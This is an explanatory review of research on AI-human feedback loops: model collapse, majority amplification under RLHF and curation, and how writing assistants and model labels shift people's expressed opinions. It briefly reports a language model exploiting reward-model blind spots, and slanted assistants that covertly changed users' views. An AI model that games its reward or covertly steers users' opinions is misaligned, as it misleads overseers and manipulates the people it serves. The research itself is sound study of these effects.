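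Test loss is also a poor guide to rare content. Suppose a view that belongs in 1% of documents falls to 0.1% of a model's output, and the model is otherwise unchanged. The average loss rises by about 0.014 per document. At a perplexity of 34, the total loss on a 500-token document is about 1,760, so the change would be too small to notice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar with generated faces. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The language experiment could not have shown much about the loss of human variety anyway, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories.

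The disagreement over whether accumulation prevents collapse is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a loop as collapsing only if its error keeps growing notably, so by their definition a model that loses glasses from its output and then stabilizes has not collapsed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, a harder test to pass. Even by the first definition, accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, according to a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026).

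For opinions, a more practical limit is that the old documents in the pool preserve arguments only on old subjects. There is no earlier text on a new subject, such as a law first proposed last month, and many of the first people to write about it may already have asked a chatbot.

### How much human text is enough?

Suppose a fixed share 1 − λ of each round's training data is reference data, meaning human-made data that no model has influenced, and the rest comes from the latest model. Using the imitation equation, Hardt shows that each round then multiplies the gap between the model and the human distribution by λ, so the gap shrinks geometrically. With half reference data, only 0.1% of the gap remains after ten rounds. The gap still closes if the share of reference data shrinks over time, provided the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would be enough, but 1/2,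 1/4, 1/8 and so on would not.

Keeping all old data makes convergence much slower. If every round adds r units of reference data and g units of model output to the pool, Hardt finds that the gap after t rounds shrinks like

t^(−r/(r + g))

which is polynomial convergence. With equal amounts of each, and a starting pool the size of one round's additions, 34% of the gap remains after ten rounds. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 126 rounds. So accumulation is a good way to preserve a varied starting pool and a poor way to repair a narrow one, because the early data continue to weigh on every later model.

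Hardt's model stays the same when it is trained without reference data, because with unlimited samples of its own output it learns exactly the distribution it already had. The losses in the collapse experiments must therefore come from factors missing from the equation: finite samples, imperfect fitting, and text or image generation methods that favor probable output.

Once those are included, the amount of human data needed depends on what one wants to preserve. In the simplified language model of Seddik and colleagues, reusing a large set of real data in every round keeps average variety close to its original level, even if there is far more synthetic data. Their bound guarantees that later models also stay close to the first one word by word only if the amount of synthetic data grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of real data. They conclude that there should be far less synthetic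 data than real data.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. The ratio rises as the rarest human content gets rarer. If the rarest view has a 1% share and models generate text without bias, the guarantee requires more than 20,000 human documents for every synthetic one. That much human data is sufficient but far from necessary, because in the same case, with perfect training, their underlying equation converges for any positive share of human data, as Hardt's does.

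Their equation is more informative when the model's sampling is biased. Developers can bias it by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes likely outputs likelier. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratios between probabilities, so a model that has learned a 90/10 split produces one of about 99/1. Suppose people are split 90/10 and half of each round's data is human. At this temperature, the minority view's share settles at 5.1%, about half its true share, because the synthetic half contains almost none of it. With 90% human data it settles at 9.1%, and with no human data the view disappears. Further rounds do not change these shares.

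Filtering can have a similar effect. Developers often select the best synthetic data before training, usually by how close it is to some reference. Qiao and colleagues study what happens when that reference covers only part of the real distribution, as when a hospital judges synthetic records by comparing them with those of its own patients. For normal distributions, they prove that repeatedly selecting samples near one target drives variance to zero even when data accumulate. The variance declines as a power law, quickly at first and then slowly.

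The image experiments support this less clearly. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, selecting the images closest to the average of a skewed reference set gave a recall of 0.35, against 0.48 for random selection. On a collection of celebrity faces, the same method beat random selection, 0.46 to 0.28. Combining references from several institutions raised recall to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on the faces. The effect of selection therefore depends heavily on how broad the reference set is, and selection is not harmful in itself. For text about a disputed question, a filter that favors documents resembling mainstream newspapers could remove minority views that a random sample would have kept.

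### When the human text is influenced too

All of these studies divide training data into human and synthetic text, and few account for text that a person wrote but whose positions came from a chatbot. Such text doesn't qualify as reference data just because a person wrote it.

Suppose people write half of each round's training text, and 30% of what they write repeats positions taken from the current model. The uninfluenced share is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. The other 65% follows the model, either because the model wrote it or because a person copied its position. In Hardt's equation, this makes λ 0.65, so the gap shrinks to 65% of its previous size each round, instead of 50%. The 30% is an illustrative assumption. It counts only text whose position came from the model, so it excludes arguments that people made themselves and only asked a chatbot to polish.

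The table compares this case with one in which all the human text is uninfluenced.

| | No human text copies the model | 30% of human text copies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenced share of each round's data | 50% | 35% |
| Gap left after 10 rounds, training on the latest data only | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Rounds needed to reduce the gap to a tenth, keeping all data | about 126 | about 970 |
| Final share of a 10% minority view, at temperature 0.5 | 5.1% | 3.6% |
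| Chance that a 1% view is missing from the uninfluenced text, with 100 documents per round | 61% | 70% |

If developers train only on the latest data and the model's sampling is unbiased, copying slows the return to the human distribution but does not prevent it. The gap falls below 1% after 11 rounds instead of seven. The delay is much longer if developers keep all their data, because copying changes the exponent in Hardt's formula from 0.5 to 0.35. At two rounds a year, 970 rounds would take nearly 500 years.

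With biased sampling, copying also changes where the loop settles. The minority view ends at 3.6% because people are repeating the model's output, and the model has already removed most of that view.

The last row is the least alarming, despite its high percentages. As long as some uninfluenced people still hold the 1% view and write about it, the view can return after a round that misses it. With 35 uninfluenced documents per round, it appears in at least one of them about every third round, and a model trained on that round can learn it again. Loss was permanent in the first table only because no outside text was added.

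Removing every machine-written document would still leave some model influence in the dataset. In this example, 30% of the remaining documents would repeat the previous model's positions, so the gap would shrink to 30% of its previous size each round. That fast decline depends on the other 70% continuing to express what people would have thought without the model. If exposure to the model has lasting effects on those opinions, a rare view can disappear from the data even when people wrote every document.

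## Does learning from users' ratings favor the majority more each round?

A model that learns only by copying text can, with enough data, keep a 60/40 split of opinion through any number of retraining rounds. Training on ratings instead teaches the model to produce answers that score well, and an answer that 60% of people prefer scores better than one that 40% prefer. This can narrow the model's output even if users' preferences stay the same, though exposure to its answers may also change what they prefer.

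### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer in favor of charging cars to enter the city centre, 40% prefer an answer in favor of the present rules, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these raters exactly when the first answer's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points, higher. The earlier RLHF formula then applies, with its β written as 1/w, where w is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the odds of the model giving it rather than the other become

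final odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/w)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and pointed out how extreme it is at the settings developers use. With w = 1, the model would match the raters' 60/40 split, but developers typically set w between 0.01 and 0.1. At w = 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 rise to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time. The effective number of positions falls from 1.96 among the raters to 1.09 in the model's answers.

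If the developer starts the next round from this model, the odds multiply by 58 again and the probability of the majority's answer reaches 99.97%. The table shows the same calculation for other majorities, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds.

| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share of output after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
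| 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When the majority is 60% or more, nearly all of the shift toward its view happens in the first round. Repetition matters most when opinion is almost evenly divided. A two-point lead, which could easily be due to who happened to do the rating, grows into near-unanimity after ten rounds.

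This growth depends on where each round starts. If the developer restarts from the original model each round and collects new ratings, the 60% majority's answer stays at 98.3%, because the preferences and the starting point are the same. Starting from the previous round's model is also realistic. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that practical methods can apply the penalty relative to that model.

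Amplifying the majority is sometimes desirable. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the rest choose wrongly by mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is more accurate than its raters, much as a majority vote would be. However, the formula does not distinguish such mistakes from real differences in values.

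The formula also describes a perfectly trained model, and real training stops short of that, but Slocum and colleagues still saw narrowing in practice. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to people's choices without a separate reward model and has the same ideal outcome. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the model often gave the doctor the same name. The researchers propose a training method that controls variety separately from the penalty.

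A 60/40 split can become 98/2 even with a reward model that predicts every rater perfectly. Gauthier and colleagues study a different failure, which lowers the quality of answers. In their case, the reward model has blind spots and the language model learns to exploit them. Developers then retrain the reward model on the exploitative answers, which can reinforce its errors. In a small test, they added a correction for the language model's influence on the next reward model. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the corrected model's answers in 63% of comparisons, or 55% when the correction had no access to the true preferences.

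### Majority or compromise?

With three or more answers, the top-ranked answer isn't necessarily the one most people like best. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley–Terry training in the idealized case ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. An answer that nobody minds can therefore rank above one that many people love and many others hate.

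For example, suppose 45 residents want to restrict cars and 40 want to lift all restrictions, and both groups have the present rules as their second choice. Another 15 like the present rules best, and eight of them would rather restrict cars than lift the restrictions. The present rules get the highest score because they beat restricting cars by 55 to 45 and lifting the restrictions by 60 to 40. If the model starts out equally likely to argue for each position and the penalty weight is 0.1, it ends up defending the present rules 89% of the time, though only 15% of residents like them best. It argues for restricting cars 9% of the time and for lifting the restrictions 2% of the time.

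Such a model may be a reasonable mediator, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to learn what the city's residents think. That person would probably conclude that the dispute was minor.

Some developers narrow the data even before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers and treat the other choices as noise. A pair that split raters 51 to 49 then looks the same as one that split them 99 to 1.

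### When users' choices become training data

Developers can get a similar result without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. A public dataset, JourneyDB, contains only these enlarged pictures. A model trained on such data learns from its predecessor's output after users have curated it.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a loop in which the model produces K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward, and the next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies every answer's probability by e^r and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the result matches RLHF with a KL penalty weight of 1/t. For example, if users prefer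 one of two answers 60/40 and the model starts out giving both equally often, ten such rounds raise the preferred answer's share to 98.3%. RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.1 reaches the same share in one round.

The majority's answer gains share more slowly when users have fewer answers to choose from. With two choices, it reaches 89% after ten rounds instead of 98%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the final result is still the same. The average of e^r, where r is an answer's score, rises every round until only the highest-scoring answers remain. Answers tied for the top score all survive, in their original proportions. Variety that users are indifferent to can therefore last, but a slight, consistent preference against an answer eventually eliminates it.

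In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues had a model generate 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500, using a classifier in place of human users. When selection favored airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. Another version favored any image that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever its class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because some are easier to recognize than others. Ratings for clarity might do the same to opinions if some positions are easier to explain clearly, although the experiment did not test this.

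When two thirds of each round's data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before leveling off. But real data may not fully restore the original balance. Suppose the real data split 60/40, users choose between two answers, and 60% of them prefer the majority's. The majority's answer then settles at 65% of the model's output if half of each round's data are real, and at 84% if only a tenth are.

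The general guarantees require much more reference data than that. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the loop converges quickly to a single outcome if the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for pairs and three quarters for menus of four. The loop also converges below that threshold in the two-answer example, but whether it always does is an open question.

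### Do differing tastes protect variety?

The model of Ferbach and colleagues assumes that everyone scores answers the same way. Zhao, Fu and Pham let tastes vary and found that a loop without reference data still converges on the answers with the highest average utility. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two groups with clearly different tastes that take turns choosing from large menus. In this model, however, the mix of outputs settles close to each group's share of the choices, even without human data.

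The results differ because the papers model a choice differently. Zhao, Fu and Pham draw the variation in taste separately for each answer, as if a different person had judged each one. Each answer then has one average score, and the answer with the highest average wins. In the model of Falahati and colleagues, one person judges all the answers, so someone who holds the minority view picks the answer that expresses it, however unpopular it is with others. This second model is closer to how a chatbot user chooses.

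The result from Falahati and colleagues holds only when preferences are strong. Suppose the groups are 60% and 40% of users, and everyone scores their own side's answer three points higher and so chooses it over the other 95% of the time. The researchers' bounds then put the majority's final share between 58% and 63%. But if there are just two answers and people choose their own side's answer 60% of the time or less, the researchers' update rule lets the majority's answer take over completely.

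It also needs large menus of answers. If a user with the minority view sees only two answers, both from the majority's side, they have to pick one, and curation adds it to the training data. The table shows how often the model ends up giving the minority's answer if it starts out giving both sides' answers equally often and all users choose their own side's answer whenever it is on the menu.

| Answers on each menu | Minority is 40% of users | 20% of users | 10% of users |
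|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 0% |
| 20 | 40% | 20% | 8% |

In this simple model, a minority's answer survives only if its supporters make up more than 1/K of users, where K is the number of answers on the menu. When users choose between two answers, any majority wins outright. Larger menus therefore help people find the answer they want when tastes conflict sharply. When everyone gives the answers the same scores, larger menus instead eliminate competing answers faster, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) also finds in a model where preferences can change.

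*The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that repeated Bradley–Terry selection by two curators who disagree cannot do all three of the following: keep content across everything they disagree about, give them equal influence, and reach the same outcome from every starting model.

### Answers that users never see

A reward model is less vulnerable than curation when raters choose among only a few answers, because a comparison between two versions of the majority's answer provides no information about the minority's answer, rather than counting against it. But almost all comparisons soon become this kind. In the 60/40 example, if each rater sees two independent outputs of the latest model, only about 34 pairs in 1,000 contain both positions after the first round. After the second, the expected number is 0.6, and there is a 55% chance that 1,000 pairs include none. In that case, the ratings would give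 a developer no evidence that two fifths of the raters disagree with the model.

When a view is missing from the answers offered, people who hold it can also be counted as supporting a different one. Suppose a model argues for removing all cars from the centre in 1% of its answers. A menu of four answers will include that position about 4% of the time. Residents who hold it will usually have to choose something else, probably a charge for cars, and their choices will count as support for the charge even though their beliefs haven't changed.

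Near-duplicate answers also distort scores. An answer's Borda score depends on which alternatives it faces, and a language model often words the same point in many ways. For example, an answer that beats answer X 70% of the time and answer Y 40% of the time scores 55% against one copy of each. Against one copy of X and nine paraphrases of Y, it scores 43%, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn that this problem can grow as models get better at paraphrasing. It could also help narrow the range of opinions, since a model that has begun to favor one answer will supply more paraphrases of it for the next comparison.

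### Models that train on each other's output

Developers also train on text and images from other companies' models, whose users may have different preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, tested this with two image generators. A scoring rule imitated each generator's users, with one group preferring warm colors and the other cool colors. In each round, half of the training images were real and half were curated outputs, some of them from the other generator.

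The researchers then added 2,000 curated images per round to the warm model's data, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%. When at most 30% of the generated images in that data came from the cool model, the extra curation made the warm model's output warmer, as intended. When the cool model supplied a larger share, the added images included many that suited its users, and the extra curation made the warm model's output less warm. Zhang and colleagues also show mathematically that curation can backfire even when the added data alone would move the model in the intended direction, because the change also affects the other model, whose output feeds back into the first model's training.

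The experiment measured how well each model suited its own users, not the variety of opinions. However, it casts doubt on one way a chatbot maker might try to preserve an unusual view its users hold, which is to collect more of their choices between answers. If many of those answers come from a larger rival's model, the added choices could instead move the chatbot toward the preferences of the rival's users.

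### Raters who leave

So far, the same people have kept rating in every round. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when people who get poor results stop using a system. The number of users from each group in the next round is

current users × the fraction who stay + new users

where the fraction who stay falls as the group's average error rises. Developers retrain on data from whoever is left, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model, gets worse results and shrinks further.

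In one simulation, two groups each started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 new ones per round. The first model served both about equally well. Random fluctuations then left one group with slightly less data, and retraining amplified the difference. After 500 rounds, there was almost no data from that group, and the model served it badly.

A simpler example more closely resembles a dispute over opinions. Two equal groups want the answers −1 and +1, and the model gives the average of what its users want. The fraction of a group that stays is e^(−error), where error is the squared distance between the model's answer and the one the group wants. An answer of 0 treats the groups equally, but this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the answer moves toward it, more of its members stay, and the gap between the groups grows by about 10% per round at first. Eventually the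 model gives one group exactly what it wants, and only about 2% of the other group's users stay from one round to the next.

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, this instability generally arises when serving one group better makes results sufficiently worse for the others, where how much worse is sufficient depends on how readily people leave. Giving a single answer to a divisive question fits that description well. A chatbot that explained both positions might satisfy both groups and avoid the problem. People also use chatbots for many reasons, and someone who relies on one for work is unlikely to leave over its view of car charges.

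But such a user could easily stop rating its answers on politics, and the effect on preference data would be the same. Suppose that in the 60/40 example a fifth of the remaining minority raters stop after each round, while everyone in the majority continues. After five rounds, 82% of the remaining raters prefer the majority's answer, although no one has changed their mind. Restarting from the original model each round would no longer hold the majority's answer at 98.3%, because after the first departures the raters are split 65/35, and training on their choices brings it to 99.8%.

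There is little direct evidence of such departures. Hashimoto and colleagues tested a text autocomplete system with paid online workers. Training that gave more weight to the users for whom the system's error was highest made minority users more satisfied and reduced the growth of the disparity. A follow-up, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), found theoretically that some common fairness rules can make the imbalance worse over time, and that a rule works only if it equalizes whatever drives people away. Neither study measured whether people stop rating a chatbot because they disagree with it.

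### Fine-tuning that preserves variety

Further training does not always make a model's answers more uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small language models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They measured how often two of a model's answers matched, and how often two answers from respondents in the same demographic group did. A ratio of 1 between these rates means the model's answers are as varied as the people's.

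Before this training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much too uniform. After about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make answers more uniform. For the model that started closest to human variety, the ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.2 before falling back to near 1.

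These results are consistent with the formula behind the 98.3% because the training goal was different. The models learned to reproduce the distribution of answers, as in the imitation equation, and more data brought them closer to that distribution. Preference training optimizes for high scores, and Skobelev and colleagues accept that the resulting narrowing persists however much preference data developers collect. Evidence on how much narrowing occurs in practice is mixed. They cite an earlier study in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following, and another in which some models lost most of their variety before preference training began.

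The survey answers also made good reference data, since nearly all of them came from years before chatbots were in wide use.

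## How far do people's words and ratings move after they use a model?

The calculations so far have taken the strength of a model's influence, λ or β, as given. Experiments can estimate it by comparing people who have just used a model with people who have not. Some experiments measure the wording or content of a text, others measure the opinion it expresses, and a few measure the attitude its author later reports in a survey. An anonymous survey answer is still an expressed opinion, but it is probably closer to private belief than text written with a chatbot's help.

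### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. They could accept suggestions with the tab key or keep typing. Separate judges then labeled the opinion in each sentence.

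People who wrote alone argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good and in 38% that it is bad. Writing with an assistant that favored one side made sentences on that side about twice as likely. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the average opinion in the posts moved 0.29 toward the assistant's side, or half a standard deviation. Convenience explains part of this shift, since the opinions of people who finished within 160 seconds moved 0.38, but the opinions of those who took four to six minutes still moved 0.20.

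In the survey that followed in the same session, attitudes shifted less than half as far as the writing had, measured in standard deviations. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). A developer who collected the posts would overestimate how much the writers had changed their minds.

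Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, but a larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In their first experiment, with 1,485 participants, an assistant that favored standardized testing shifted attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with a control group. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved toward its side, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the slant made no difference.

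Ordinary products are presumably less slanted on any one issue. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studies another slanted assistant, defends the design as an extreme case that makes the mechanism easier to observe. It adds that any assistant must favor some framings and arguments over others. Models can also influence people without co-writing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to the summary's stance than those who didn't.

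### A shift in the average or a loss of variety?

None of these shifts necessarily reduces the variety of opinions. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the gaps between them don't change. When people choose among a few fixed positions, the effect on variety depends on where they start. Jakesch and colleagues' control group was split almost evenly between yes, no and undecided, which is 3.0 effective positions, so any push had to reduce variety. With 45% answering yes, the effective number is at most 2.9. If only 20% had said yes at the start and the rest had been evenly divided, the same ten-point push would have raised the effective number from 2.9 to 3.0.

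Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for variety when only a fraction x of people use a model:

D(x) = (1 − x)² D₀ + x² D₁ + 2x(1 − x) D₀₁

Here D₀ is the average dissimilarity between two texts by people who worked alone, D₁ is the average between two texts by people who used the model, and D₀₁ is the average between one text from each group. Suppose D₀ is 0.6 and D₁ is 0.4. If D₀₁ is 0.5, variety falls steadily, to 0.5 when half the population uses the model and 0.4 when everyone does. But if the model's users write about very different things from everyone else and D₀₁ is 0.8, variety rises at first and is 0.65 at half adoption, then falls to 0.4 at full adoption. Someone who measured variety early on could conclude that the model had enriched public debate.

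In their own experiment, variety generally fell as adoption rose. They collected 50 texts for each combination of task and way of working. One task was to explain why the stars are disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested energy-stealing aliens, a huge cloud and an artist erasing an illusion, while three answers from the model all involved dark matter. Variety fell most when the researchers assumed that users copied the model's answers. Texts were more varied when people edited the model's draft or had the model finish theirs, but still less varied than when people worked alone.

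Other experiments on creative and argumentative writing had similar results. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found the resulting stories more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were also more similar to each other. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a controlled study by Padmakumar and He in which co-writing with a model tuned to follow instructions made different people's argumentative essays less varied. These results concern content, and two essays can have similar content while taking opposite sides.

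*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of individual texts becoming more varied while texts across a group become more alike. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote about a favorite food, a festival or holiday and a public figure, and composed an email asking for leave. Just over half of them saw autocomplete suggestions. With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a larger increase (d = 0.44) than within either country (d = 0.26 and 0.33). A classifier correctly separated the two groups' emails 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Yet the Indian participants' vocabulary became more varied within each text, rising to the American level and removing that difference between the countries.

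The suggestions may also have changed what people wrote about. The assistant's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone named sushi as their favorite food, but it appeared in three of the 36 food essays that Indians wrote with suggestions. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

### More extreme or more neutral?

Two studies of opinion writing found shifts in different directions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's numerical rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which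 ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, they rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI was involved.

The readers' impressions also became more uniform on 22 of 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers who had sounded hesitant in their own words gained about 18 points, while those who had already sounded confident gained fewer than three. This makes it harder for readers to tell who is unsure. More uniform impressions are not evidence that the writers expressed fewer positions. If writers on both sides sound more extreme, their expressed opinions may even be farther apart. The study measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own attitudes changed.

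Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found more neutrality instead. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among them than in the control group, which had no access. Those who used the model lightly or not at all wrote essays much like the control group's. But people chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the control group from the start.

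A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues gave 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, to three models for revision. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in many different directions. The models made larger changes that mostly went the same way, often toward support for self-driving cars, even when told to correct only the grammar. A writer who accepted such an edit without reading it closely could publish a conclusion they had never reached.

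The two studies' results may differ because the models received different information. Röttger and colleagues gave the model the writer's position, and its output supported that position. Someone who asks a chatbot an open question about money and happiness is more likely to get a balanced answer. If so, the same tool could make decided people sound more certain and undecided people sound more noncommittal.

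### Do resistance and editing protect variety?

Many users ignore or edit a model's suggestions. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, about a quarter of the people who had an assistant accepted no suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, and changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in about six out of ten tasks.

Being able to reject or edit a model's text protects variety less than one might expect. Despite the low acceptance rate, suggestions supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. When Röttger and colleagues asked participants to edit the AI version, participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly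 in minor ways. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

The way people use a model seems to matter more. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions and found that AI revision made some features of the essays more uniform but increased the differences in how many perspectives they considered. With a more specific prompt, the same model increased variety in depth of argument instead of reducing it. The study did not observe students working with a chatbot over several turns. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that giving the AI a range of personas can reduce convergence, and Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing several models and letting people work through ideas with them helped preserve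 variety.

Using a model can also improve people's judgment. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A developer would have no reason to prevent this kind of change.

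### When raters see the model's answer first

Studies of labeling show the strongest effects. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, such as a speaker's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labeled each quote, and they often disagreed because the task was subjective. In the main experiment, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked when they worked unaided. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, that share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 28–38%.

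Haste probably doesn't explain the effect, since annotators who saw suggestions took at least as long as those who didn't. They also passed simple comprehension checks about as often. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

Agreement between annotators and the model rose, but not every rare label became less common. "Basing decisions on data" had been the least common personal motive for vaccination, with four quotes. With the model's suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second place. A model can therefore make a rare category common while reducing disagreement between the people who apply it.

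The study also gives an example of the false confirmation that Qiu and colleagues describe. GPT-4 had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.47 when scored against labels from unaided annotators. The same model scored 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

Annotators can resist a model's suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who labeled opinions in tweets corrected many of the wrong ones. Such mistakes are presumably easier to reject than a plausible reading of an ambiguous quote.

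When people compare two chatbot answers to produce preference data, they normally don't see a verdict from the model on which is better, so its influence would have to come from earlier conversations. None of these labeling experiments tested that. Glickman and Sharot came closer by studying judgments people made before seeing the AI's answer to the same question.

In the main experiment, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They called 53% of the groups sad, although the correct figure was 50%. An image classifier trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and called 65% sad. Another 50 people then did the same task, but after giving each answer they saw the classifier's and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% when the other answer came from a person. Their first answers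 also drifted over 300 trials, from 50% sad before they used the classifier to 61% sad in the last block.

Another experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. A hundred people chose the likeliest financial manager from six faces of different races and genders, before and after viewing such pictures. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%, while a control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no significant change. The choices also became less varied. The effective number of groups among them fell from 5.4 to 5.1, and the share choosing a black man, the rarest choice at the start, fell from 6.6% to 5.6%.

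### Does the influence last?

These experiments provide very little evidence about the weeks after exposure. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people minutes after they finished writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues first measured opinions weeks before the task, so they could show that people had moved from an earlier opinion, but they did not check later whether people moved back. Glickman and Sharot found that influence carried over from one judgment to the next within a session, but they leave open how long it lasts.

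The one sign of a longer effect is an earlier study, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people's creative work remained more uniform after they lost access to AI assistance. But people can keep a habit of writing in a certain way without a lasting change of opinion.

### How strong is one exposure?

Under imitation, λ is the fraction of the distance to the model's position that people cover. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, people moved from 32% to 38% and the model's position was 85%, so λ was about 0.1. The table gives λ for the other experiments, calculated the same way. For the writing assistant, this calculation relies on the assumption that 86% of suggestions supported the intended side, which is the share judges found for full sentences.

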